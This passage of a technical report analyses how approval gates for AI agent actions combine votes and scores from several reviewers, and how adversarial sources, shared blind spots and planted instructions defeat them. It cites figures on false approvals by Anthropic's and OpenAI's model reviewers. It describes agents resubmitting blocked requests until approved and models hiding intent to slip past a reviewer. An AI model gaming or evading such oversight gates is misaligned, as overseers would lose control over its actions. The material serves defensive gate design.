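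Turkmen and colleagues fitted the copula to pairs of models and used it to predict how often one, two, three or more models would be wrong on the same item. The predictions closely matched the data, including how rarely nine or more models were wrong together. They concluded that the copula is an appropriate model of these errors.

Chen argues that this same model underestimates joint failure, but differences between the two studies help reconcile their results. Turkmen and colleagues used 12 models, while Chen used 67 and found that the gap between predicted and actual joint failure grows with the size of the pool. Their items had two possible answers, while Chen's clearest gaps came from open-ended tasks. They also compared whole distributions, and cases where every model fails are a very small part of those. A prediction for these cases could be off by a factor of two without visibly worsening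 the fit.

For a five-source gate that requires three approvals, the copula may therefore give a reasonable first estimate. Chen's gap should be fairly small with only five sources, and the gate's reliability depends on how often three or more are wrong together, not just all five. But a designer would have to fit the copula to how the gate's own reviewers judge unsafe actions, since neither team tested approval decisions.

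Even under this model, adding sources has a limited effect. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if every source has accuracy α and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, the error of the best possible combiner approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

as the number of sources grows. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The theorem assumes that the two verdicts are equally likely to be correct and that sources err equally often on both. With sources that are wrong 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.55 gives a floor of about 0.09%, and a correlation of 0.78 gives about 0.4%.

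That floor applies to the most accurate combiner, which here is a majority vote. Under the Gaussian copula, a gate that requires unanimity would have false approvals that keep falling toward zero as the designer added sources, but false blocks would rise. If some unsafe actions fool every available reviewer, just as every model failed on Chen's mathematics problems, the false approval rate will level off at the rate of those actions while false blocks continue to rise.

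## How should a gate combine scores and probabilities?

Voting counts a hesitant approval the same as a confident one. Many sources can report more than a verdict. For example, a model reviewer can give the probability that an action is safe. A gate that uses this information can approve more safe actions, but an adversarial source can then exaggerate its confidence as well as give a false verdict.

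### Adding up the evidence

The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the action is safe than if it is unsafe. Suppose the flow log is empty for 90% of replicas that are safe to delete and for 9% of those that are not. An empty log then has a ratio of 10.

If the sources' errors are independent, the combiner can multiply their ratios or, more easily, add the logarithms of the ratios. We'll score each report by the base-10 logarithm of its ratio, so a ratio of 10 scores 1, a ratio of 1,000 scores 3 and a ratio of 1/10 scores −1.

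The threshold depends on the base rate and the stakes. Suppose one request in ten is unsafe, so the odds that a request is safe are 9 to 1 before any evidence. If a false approval does as much harm as 900 false blocks, the gate should approve only when the odds reach 900 to 1. The evidence must therefore have a combined ratio of at least 100, or two points. If the ratios are right and the errors are independent, no other rule causes less harm on average.

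*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) notes that this rule becomes a vote count when equally accurate sources report only verdicts. If each source is right 90% of the time, an approval has a ratio of 9 and a refusal has a ratio of 1/9. Four approvals and one refusal give a combined ratio of 729, but three approvals and two refusals give only 9, so a gate with five sources should require four approvals.

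A reviewer's stated probability already includes the base rate, so it is not a likelihood ratio. Suppose 90% of actions are safe, which gives prior odds of 9 to 1. A reviewer who is 95% sure that an action is safe puts the odds at 19 to 1, so the reviewer's own evidence has a likelihood ratio of only 19/9, or about 2.1. If three independent reviewers all say 95%, the combined odds are about 85 to 1. Multiplying their stated odds together would give 6,859 to 1, because it counts the base rate three times.

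### How one false score can outweigh the rest

Suppose the replica is in use, and the four honest sources report −1, −3, −1 and −1. A hijacked metric that reports 9 raises the total from −6 to 3, and the gate approves the deletion. If scores have no limit, one dishonest source can outweigh any number of honest ones. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) makes the same point about the standard statistical test, which a single ratio near zero or infinity can ruin.

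One remedy is clipping, which replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself. With limits of −1 and 1, the five scores become 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and the total is −3. One adversarial source can now change the total by at most two points.

The limits can be based on how many reports may be false. Suppose a database test passes for 90% of safe actions and for one unsafe action in 1,000, which gives a pass a ratio of 900. If 1% of all reports may be false, up to about 1.1% of unsafe actions could produce a pass, and the ratio falls to about 81. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) proved that a test with clipped ratios has the best worst-case performance against this kind of corruption. Under Huber's formula, no report can have a ratio above 99 if 1% of reports may be false, so such a source could never justify approval alone at a threshold of 100.

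Another remedy is trimming, in which the combiner drops the k highest and k lowest scores and adds the rest. With k = 1, it drops the 9 and the −3, and the total is again −3. Any false score that remains must lie between two honest ones.

With five sources and k = 2, trimming leaves only the median. The median reaches two points exactly when at least three sources do, so this rule is a majority vote in which each source needs strong evidence to approve.

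Trimming also discards honest warnings. If only the human knows that another team needs the replica, and the human reports −4, trimming removes that score, whereas clipping weakens it to −1. A gate should therefore trim only among sources that observe the same fact.

As in a vote, silence must not help an attacker, so the combiner should give a missing report the lowest permitted score.

### When the combiner learns nothing

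*Distributed Inference with Byzantine Data* (Vempaty, Tong and Varshney, 2013) reviews research on adversaries inside a sensor network who know the combiner's algorithm. One of the main questions in this field is how many sources an attacker must control to make the reports worthless, and the answer depends on what the attacker knows.

Kailkhura and colleagues assume that adversarial sources don't know the truth and can only falsify their own findings. Suppose again that each source's finding is right 90% of the time. If one source in five reports the opposite of what it finds, the likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 9 to about 2.8. Four approvals out of five then have a combined ratio of only 23, so the gate would have to require all five, which have a combined ratio of about 187. If half the sources reverse their findings, approvals are equally common for safe and unsafe actions.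 The combiner is then "blind" and can do no better than rely on the base rate.

Attackers who know the truth need fewer sources. Marano, Matta and Tong studied this case, and *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) describes it as the extreme one. Suppose 50 of 90 sources are honest and the other 40 are adversarial.

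- If the action is safe, 45 honest sources approve on average, and all the adversarial ones block.
- If the action is unsafe, 5 honest sources approve on average, and so do all 40 adversarial ones.

Either way, the combiner receives about 45 approvals. The attackers have blinded it with 44% of the sources.

Rubio and Víšek show in *Discriminability of Robust Test Under Heavy Contamination* that this kind of limit does not rise with the number of observations. For yes-or-no reports, their condition gives a limit of d/(1 + d), where d is the share of safe actions that an honest source approves minus the share of unsafe actions it approves. Perfect sources have d = 1, so the limit is 50%, which matches the bound N ≥ 2k + 1. Sources that are right 90% of the time have d = 0.8, so the limit is 44%.

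The limit is much lower for inattentive reviewers. Anthropic's paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, and real users approve 97% of permission prompts. If the same reviewers had both approval rates, d would be about 0.11, and attackers who knew the truth could blind the combiner by controlling about a tenth of the reviewers.

A gate's designers should assume that an attacker knows what the sources' scores mean, in which case more detailed scores may not make the gate harder to defeat. Nadendla and colleagues find that if each source reports one of M levels, an attacker must control a fraction (M − 1)/M of the sources to blind the combiner, which means making the reports useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones. That is 75% of the sources for four levels and 99.6% for 256. But they assume that the attacker knows neither whether the action is safe nor where the boundaries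 between levels lie, and so replaces each level with a random other one. An attacker who knows the scale may need only half the sources. For example, if safe actions tend to score 4 and unsafe ones 1, and the two distributions of scores are mirror images, the attacker can blind the combiner by reversing the scores from its half, turning each 4 into a 1 and each 3 into a 2, and vice versa.

*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) shows that, below the blinding point, reversing every finding isn't always the most harmful strategy. Kailkhura and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't know the voting threshold and wants as many individual reports as possible to be wrong. If unsafe actions are rare enough, this attacker should always report "block", because most actions are safe. An attacker who wants one particular deletion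 to go through would report "approve" instead, so a designer has to decide which goal to defend against.

When honest sources all hold the same information, the limit of one half is exact. In *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, Kosut and Tong study sensors that have already agreed on a message and must deliver it to a combiner. The message can get through as fast as if every sensor were honest, provided fewer than half are adversarial. Once half or more are adversarial, reliable communication is impossible for the same reason as in the argument about Monday and Tuesday.

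Their method for the first case is called "transmit-then-verify":

1. The combiner asks one randomly chosen sensor for part of the message.
2. It randomly sorts all possible versions of that part into numbered bins.
3. It asks several other random sensors for the number of the bin that holds the true version.
4. It accepts the part if more than half of their answers match, and otherwise tries another sensor.

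The sorting has to change each time, or a liar could choose a false version that falls in the same bin as the true one. A gate could use the same idea to fetch a long log from one server and compare its short fingerprints with those of copies elsewhere. The method doesn't suit reviewers, who may honestly disagree.

### The best rule against adversarial experts

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives a theoretical justification for trimming. In its model, experts answer yes or no, and the combiner outputs a probability. The adversarial experts know the truth and collude, and the honest ones may be correlated in any way. Guo and Kong measure regret, which is how much further the combiner's output is from the truth, on average, than an ideal combiner's output. The ideal combiner sees only the honest reports and knows how they are correlated.

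They prove that dropping the k highest and k lowest answers and averaging the rest gives the smallest worst-case regret, as long as the adversarial share is below a limit. If the honest experts are right 90% of the time, the regret is 0.10 with no adversaries, 0.13 if one expert in five is adversarial, and 0.30 if two in five are. Adding experts doesn't reduce the regret unless the adversarial share falls. When safe and unsafe cases are equally common, the limit is again 44%, and above it the best rule ignores the experts.

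When a gate must either approve or block, Guo and Kong's best rule is to follow one of the surviving answers, chosen at random. With three approvals out of five and k = 1, it approves two times in three. This is a poor rule for approving database deletions, because an agent could resubmit a blocked request until a random draw approved it. The rule is optimal only because the loss treats a false approval and a false block as equally bad.

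Guo and Kong also tested combiners on 100 image classifiers plus adversarial ones that always contradicted the honest majority. The randomized trimming rule and a plain majority vote were both right about 96% of the time. Their proofs cover answers chosen from a fixed list. For broader kinds of reports and correlations, they found that a small group of adversaries can do serious damage.

### Counting shared evidence twice

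Clipping and trimming limit the influence of adversarial sources, but neither corrects for sources that rely on the same evidence. Suppose a zero query count has a ratio of 10, or 1 point. If the metric, the model reviewer and the human all base their scores on that same zero, adding their points gives 3, or a ratio of 1,000, when the evidence supports a ratio of only 10. The combiner could correct for this if the designer knew exactly how the sources depended on one another. Three methods are safe without that knowledge.

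**Covariance intersection** combines estimates, such as measurements of lag. Suppose one instrument estimates the lag at 4 seconds, with an error variance of 1, and another estimates it at 6 seconds, with a variance of 4. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average is 4.4 seconds, with a variance of 0.8. But if the errors always move together, the variance of that average is 1.44, so a gate that assumed independence would be overconfident.

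Covariance intersection chooses a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computes

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V[ωx₁/V₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/V₂]

where x₁ and x₂ are the estimates, V₁ and V₂ their variances, and x and V the combined estimate and variance. With ω = 1/2, the estimate is still 4.4 seconds, but the stated variance is 1.6, which covers the worst case. The stated variance is never too small, whatever the correlation, if neither instrument understates its own. That condition rules out liars, since a source that claims a tiny variance can pull the estimate wherever it likes.

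For a single quantity, V is smallest when all the weight is on the more precise instrument, which here gives 4 seconds with a variance of 1. Combining sources helps when they estimate several quantities and each source is more precise about a different one.

**Averaging e-values** is a valid way to combine scores. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value against a hypothesis as a nonnegative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. For a gate, the hypothesis is that the action is unsafe. The flow log's likelihood ratio is an e-value because, among unsafe actions, it is 10 in 9% of cases and about 0.11 in the other 91%, which averages 1. An e-value can reach 100 for at most 1% of unsafe actions, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. A gate that requires an e-value of at least 100 therefore approves at most 1% of unsafe actions.

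The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how the sources depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever the evidence counts against the hypothesis at all, no valid rule that treats all sources alike can give stronger evidence than the average. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) explains that p-values, the more familiar measure of statistical evidence, are much harder to combine when the dependence is unknown.

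Multiplying e-values gives much stronger evidence, but it isn't always valid. Suppose three sources repeat one e-value that is 10 for a tenth of unsafe actions and 0 for the rest. Their product is 1,000 for that tenth, so it averages 100 across all unsafe actions, while a valid e-value averages at most 1. A gate with a threshold of 100 would approve 10% of unsafe actions.

Multiplying e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. A reviewer that has read the metric's report can meet the second condition by scoring only what its own evidence adds. A reviewer with nothing to add gives a score of 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

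An e-value must also be valid for every way the action could be unsafe. If the replica lags too far behind but nobody is querying it, the flow log will usually be empty and score 10. The average score for such actions is far above 1, so the score is not valid evidence that the lag is acceptable. As with votes, the gate has to judge each danger separately.

**Using only the best source** sometimes gives the best worst-case result when a gate doesn't know how its sources are correlated. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves this for decisions with two possible states and two possible actions. If the decision-maker knows how reliable each source is alone but nothing about how they are correlated, no strategy has a better worst-case average payoff than following the best source and ignoring the rest.

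In the paper's example, a treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient, and the two diseases are equally common. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases. Treating everyone who coughs is worth 8.5 per patient on average, while deciding by fever alone is worth 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

The reason lies in the shares of safe and unsafe actions that a gate approves. With each source alone, the gate can achieve certain pairs of these shares. Under the least helpful correlation between sources, using them all together achieves only mixtures of those pairs, as if the gate chose a source at random, and a mixture is never better than the best pair in it.

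This theorem applies to a gate that can only approve or block an action, when all that matters is whether the action is safe. It may also help explain why Kohli's panel of nine AI judges barely beat its best single judge. But the theorem assumes that the designer knows which source is best and that no attacker controls that source.

The result changes if the gate has a third option, such as referring the request to a specialist. De Oliveira and colleagues show that two sources may then be useful, one for choosing between blocking and referring and the other for choosing between referring and approving. Combining specialized sources can also be worthwhile if an action can be unsafe in several ways.

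### Seven rules on the same scores

The next table gives four sets of scores for the replica gate, in points.

| Situation | Metric | Flow log | Transaction status | Model reviewer | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe, moderate evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: safe, one strong source | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C: unsafe, hijacked metric | 9 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| D: unsafe, three sources repeat a stale zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

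Each rule approves if its result is at least two points (a ratio of 100). Trimming uses k = 1. The transaction status is the best single source.

| Rule | A (safe) | B (safe) | C (unsafe) | D (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points | Approve | Approve | Approve (wrong) | Approve (wrong) |
| Clip at −1 and 1, then add | Approve | Approve | Block | Approve (wrong) |
| Trim one from each end, then add | Approve | Approve | Block | Approve (wrong) |
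| Median | Block (wrong) | Block (wrong) | Block | Block |
| Average the ratios | Block (wrong) | Approve | Approve (wrong) | Block |
| Transaction status alone | Block (wrong) | Approve | Block | Block |
| Drop the highest ratio, average the rest | Block (wrong) | Block (wrong) | Block | Block |

The median protects against both the lying source and the repeated zero. Clipping and trimming protect only against the lying source, and averaging only against the repeated zero. If each source's ratio is a valid e-value and no source is adversarial, the worst-case bound for votes implies that the median approves at most 1.67% of unsafe actions.

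The last rule also protects against both. If at most k sources are adversarial, the N − k lowest ratios can't have a higher average than the ratios of N − k honest sources. That honest average is an e-value, so the gate falsely approves at most 1% of unsafe actions, even if the honest sources are correlated. This assumes that the attacker doesn't choose which sources to control after seeing their scores. Saha and Ramdas instead use clipped ratios whose running product remains valid when a limited fraction of the data is corrupt, even if the corruption depends on earlier observations.

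Guarding against dependent sources blocks far more safe actions than guarding against adversarial ones. With five independent, honest sources that are each right 90% of the time, adding their points approves about 92% of safe actions and 0.05% of unsafe ones. Clipping at −1 and 1, or trimming one score from each end, gives the same result. The other four rules block every safe action because no source reports a ratio above 9.

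Those four rules are therefore practical only with sources that can give very strong evidence. With five sources and k = 1, the last rule approves whenever two of them report ratios of at least 400. With nine sources, two sources would need ratios of at least 800 if the other seven contributed nothing, so adding weak sources makes safe actions harder to approve.

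## Which multi-source gates have been proposed or built for AI systems?

Most of the gates that researchers have proposed for AI systems count verdicts or compare answers from several models. The gates that AI companies run on their own agents instead rely on one model reviewer, with fixed rules applied before it and a person after it.

### Several AI models in parallel

deVadoss and Artzt would replace a single AI model with 3k + 1 models that receive the same input and each propose an output. Up to k of them may behave arbitrarily, and an output becomes final once 2k + 1 models agree on it. They recommend Castro and Liskov's protocol, in which one model proposes an output and the others confirm to one another that they received the same proposal before anyone acts on it. This guarantees that no two working models settle on different outputs. deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments. They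 point instead to the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running identical software and a fifth running independently written software, in case one bug affected all four.

deVadoss and Artzt let designers choose between a dedicated voter and a direct exchange of messages among the models, but in both cases they require 3k + 1 models to tolerate k faulty ones. If the designers trust the voter, 2k + 1 models are enough, as with any trusted combiner. deVadoss and Artzt concede that tolerating one faulty model quadruples the computation. With a trusted voter, it would only triple, because three models would be enough instead of four. The extra k models are worth running only when several deciders have to agree without signatures or over an unreliable network.

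The number of approvals needed also depends on whether the combiner is trusted. In an example with five models, one of them possibly faulty, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once three or four models approve. Without a trusted combiner, four are needed on an unreliable network, because with only three the faulty model could help approve two conflicting actions. With a trusted combiner, two are enough to prevent one faulty model from causing a false approval.

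In another of their examples, four of a self-driving car's modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, and a fifth identifies it as a person. The car drives on, and deVadoss and Artzt count this as a success. But if the four were wrong because they shared a blind spot, the car would hit a person. They acknowledge that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialized module detects, and they suggest requiring unanimity for extremely sensitive actions.

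### Consensus sampling

Voting works only if the outputs can match, and two models asked for the same script will rarely write it identically. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, get around this by comparing how likely each model was to write a given output. Their sources are N generative models. At least s of them are safe, meaning that they very rarely produce an unsafe output, and the other k = N − s may be adversarial. Nobody needs to know which are which. A trusted procedure combines them:

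1. Pick one of the N models at random and have it write an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the N models would have written that same output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all N.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose three models write a script to retire the replica, and s is 2. The adversarial model always writes version B, which contains a hidden backdoor. Each safe model writes B once in 10,000 times. One safe model writes version A 60% of the time, and the other writes it 40% of the time. Apart from A and B, the two safe models have no scripts in common.

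| Script | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Adversarial model | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 33.3% | 60% |
| B | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 33.3% | 0.03% |

In each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a script equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, so it is 20% for A and 0.01% for B. The adversarial model can't raise that average above the safe models' average. Over R attempts, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Ten attempts give a limit of 0.1% here. The actual risk is about 0.045%, because the procedure usually accepts A and stops early. The limit holds for every definition of "unsafe", so the combiner doesn't need one.

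The main attraction of consensus sampling is that it can reject dangerous outputs that a reviewer would miss. Kalai and colleagues point out that some dangers, including certain planted vulnerabilities and hidden messages, are provably undetectable by inspecting the output. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with version B, but consensus sampling rejects it because the other models would almost never have written it.

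The drawback is that the method may abstain. Each attempt in the example fails about 80% of the time, so ten attempts end without a script in about 11% of cases. Thirty attempts reduce this to about 0.1% but raise the limit on risk to 0.3%.

How often the procedure abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. To compute the overlap, take the lowest probability that any of these models gives to each possible output, and add up the results. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and the two safe models in the example have an overlap of 0.4. If most of the N models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

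(1 − overlap / s)^R

When more than k + 1 models are safe, this formula can use the overlap among the k + 1 safe models that match best.

These conditions match the counts for a trusted combiner. The limit on risk holds even if only one model is safe, so k + 1 models are enough to prevent unsafe outputs. But adversarial models can then force the procedure to abstain every time, just as a single refusal blocks a gate that requires unanimity. The limit on abstention requires a safe majority, which means N ≥ 2k + 1. Kalai and colleagues note that their problem has looser requirements than Byzantine agreement, because the models don't have to agree on their probabilities.

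The main practical obstacle is that the overlap between models, even well-behaved ones, can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. Kalai and colleagues suggest having the large models write only short hints for a small, trusted model that produces the actual output. The combiner also needs each model's true probabilities, and the risk adds up over repeated use. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments.

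Consensus sampling can't replace the replica gate, because it only protects against outputs that a minority of the models would produce. If every model reads the false zero, they will all write the deletion command, and the procedure will output it.

### Language-model agents that try to agree among themselves

Consensus sampling uses ordinary code to combine its sources. Several experiments have instead tested what happens when language models must reach agreement by talking to one another.

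In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task with nothing at stake. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to agree on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. In 600 runs without an adversary, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Groups using Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Merely mentioning possible adversaries in the prompt reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

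Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversarial agents to eight honest ones, and success became even rarer. The groups mostly failed by running out of time and seldom settled on a bad result. In a gate that treats silence as no approval, these timeouts would be false blocks. The adversaries were weaker than Byzantine ones because they had to send everyone the same message.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model. Agreement often failed even when N was at least 3k + 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a working method exists but not that agents following a prompt will find it. They then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that removed the k highest and k lowest numbers before each agent saw them. With two adversaries and the standard settings, the success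 rate rose from 10% in ten runs without the filter to 100% in ten runs with it. Even with no adversaries, removing six numbers from each end raised the rate from 60% to 100%.

The filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit, but only because the adversaries pushed toward the ends of the scale, where the filter discards values. Anand and Pappas say that an adversary who stayed within the honest range could evade it. Agreeing on an arbitrary number is also easier than agreeing on the right answer, so the result supports using code to reach agreement but is little evidence about whether the agreed verdict would be correct.

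*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven agents can reach the right answer even when six are Byzantine. Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbor that is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The best version measured each model's confidence from its internal activity and got every question right.

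However, the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo next to GPT-4o-mini. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models get them right and weak ones don't. The results therefore show that confidence can identify the better model, but the method doesn't beat the Byzantine bound. In the version where agents state their own confidence, a single liar claiming 100% could win over every less confident neighbor. Even without liars, that version answered only 30% of the safety questions correctly when all seven agents could communicate.

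*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) separates the agents that write answers from the evaluators that score them. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to each evaluator's set of scores. On 100 exam questions, the chosen answer was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% and 50% for two voting schemes. Jo and Park calculated the voting results by assuming that each scheme would accept an answer of a certain rank, rather than by running the schemes.

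In a more informative test, eight honest evaluators and a varying number of adversarial ones scored the answers to one question. The adversaries gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six adversaries but failed with seven, even though the honest evaluators still had a majority.

The bound N ≥ 2k + 1 would allow seven adversaries out of fifteen, but it assumes that honest sources agree. Here the honest scores varied. When honest reports are scattered, a geometric median can land exactly on a cluster of identical false reports, which probably explains the failure. A plain median of the total scores would have resisted this attack. Judging by the honest scores that Jo and Park print, the bad answer would have received 39 out of 100 and the best two answers 66 each.

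### Evidence and rules in place of votes

Letting reviewers confer before they vote also makes their votes less independent. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) models a debate in which each participant moves part of the way toward the group's average in every round. The differences between participants shrink, but any error in the average remains. If five independent reviewers each move halfway in every round, the effective number of reviewers falls from 5 to 2 after one round and to 1.25 after two. In this simple model the average gets no worse, but a requirement that all five approve loses its value because it ends up giving the same result as a majority vote taken before the debate.

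The alternative uses a fixed program to combine signed readings from physically separate systems, rather than counting models. Language models may only propose an action and show step by step how it follows from the readings, in a form the program can check. The program approves the action only if it would be safe under every fault that the readings haven't ruled out.

Suppose a main database stops answering. If it has crashed, promoting a replica is the right repair, but if it is healthy and only cut off from the network, promotion would create two main databases. The program has to rule out the second possibility before it approves the promotion, and it can run read-only checks to do so.

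In an early pilot with 40 cases and five models, this kind of strict checking blocked every unsafe action, but also all 19 necessary repairs. The program had rejected 140 of 284 derivations. He and Yu then let the models correct badly formed derivations and request more readings. They report no unsafe approvals in later tests, as long as their assumptions held, including a correct set of rules and a complete list of possible faults. He and Yu labeled the test cases themselves. They concede that for small, fully structured problems, an ordinary program without a language model does better.

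*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate for agents that issue refunds or change customer accounts. A separate program checks each proposed tool call against trusted records and formal rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the program denies a call, it gives feedback that the agent can use to submit a corrected one.

### The gates that AI developers run

Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review each send only some of a programming agent's actions to a model reviewer. In auto mode, fixed rules approve actions that only read files, and edits inside the project also skip review. Codex, OpenAI's agent, runs inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. Auto-review judges only requests to go beyond those limits.

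The two companies made opposite choices about evidence. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve, and the results of its commands because they may contain planted instructions. A separate detector screens those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. An attacker therefore has to get past the detector and also make the agent issue a command that looks acceptable to the reviewer, which hasn't seen the planted text.

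OpenAI's reviewer sees command results, according to OpenAI's documentation, and can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely runs them. Like Anthropic's reviewer, it doesn't see the agent's private reasoning.

In the replica example, Anthropic's reviewer can judge whether the user asked for the deletion, but it can't determine from the commands alone whether queries are running. OpenAI's reviewer could query the database and discover that the zero is false, or it could read the zero in the agent's results and accept it as correct. Anthropic has since given its reviewer some facts about the environment, such as which unsaved changes a command could discard.

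In auto mode, either of the reviewer's two stages can approve an action by itself, so they work like two sources with an approval threshold of one. The stages also probably make many of the same mistakes, because they use the same model and nearly the same prompt.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto mode also lets the agent try another approach, but hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

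The next table gives the measured error rates. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison between the companies.

| Gate | Test | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Real actions by its staff's agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not measured |
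| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 9.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not measured |
| OpenAI | Real requests that users had approved | Not measured | 0.9% |

OpenAI's 0.9% figure may include requests that users should have refused. Its miss rate is 0.7% for three kinds of attack, but rises to 9.8% when the test also includes deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

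An outside test of auto mode produced far worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a study by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, who gave the agent 128 tasks such as cleaning up branches and canceling jobs. They varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The gate allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). A Claude model did the labeling, with some human checks. Vague instructions are a known weakness of this reviewer, and some of the actions may have been project edits that were never sent to it. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of the gate's error rate in ordinary use, but it suggests how badly the gate can do on ambiguous requests to delete things.

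### The case for and against model reviewers

Both companies argue that the realistic alternative, approval by a user tired of permission prompts, is worse. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers missed far more dangerous commands than auto mode did. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

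Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent, because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic commissioned a test that gives some idea of the benefit. Planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Against recent Claude models, they succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it, so most of the protection in Claude's case came from the agent itself.

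He and Yu object that agreement among language models is not physical evidence. Adding reviewers who all read the same transcript would not answer this objection. The companies claim less for their gates than the objection assumes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They also say Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intent, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act entirely within the sandbox. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

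Under the earlier bounds, a gate with one model reviewer has k = 0 for any action that only the reviewer judges, because one wrong or hijacked reviewer is enough to approve it. That may be acceptable when mistakes are easy to undo. For a production database, the reviewer's approval could count as one source, alongside a program that queries the replica directly and a person who knows who still uses the database.

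## How can one test whether a gate meets its bound?

A gate's bound holds only if at most k sources are adversarial and the honest ones make no more mistakes than the threshold allows. Testers can estimate honest mistakes by giving the sources a sample of unsafe requests and counting the wrong approvals. They can't estimate k that way, because an attacker who controls a source can let it report truthfully during the test. To estimate k, designers have to identify which accounts, machines and data feeds could corrupt several sources at once, then check their list by deliberately breaking parts of the system.

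### How many unsafe cases a test needs

If a gate wrongly approves a fraction p of unsafe actions, the chance of at least one false approval in n independent cases is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this formula to programs that control aircraft and other dangerous machinery. When p is 3/n, the chance of at least one false approval in n unsafe cases is about 95%. So if a gate makes none in n such cases, testers can be 95% confident that its false-approval rate is below about 3/n.

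| Rate to rule out | Unsafe cases needed with no false approvals | Unsafe cases needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

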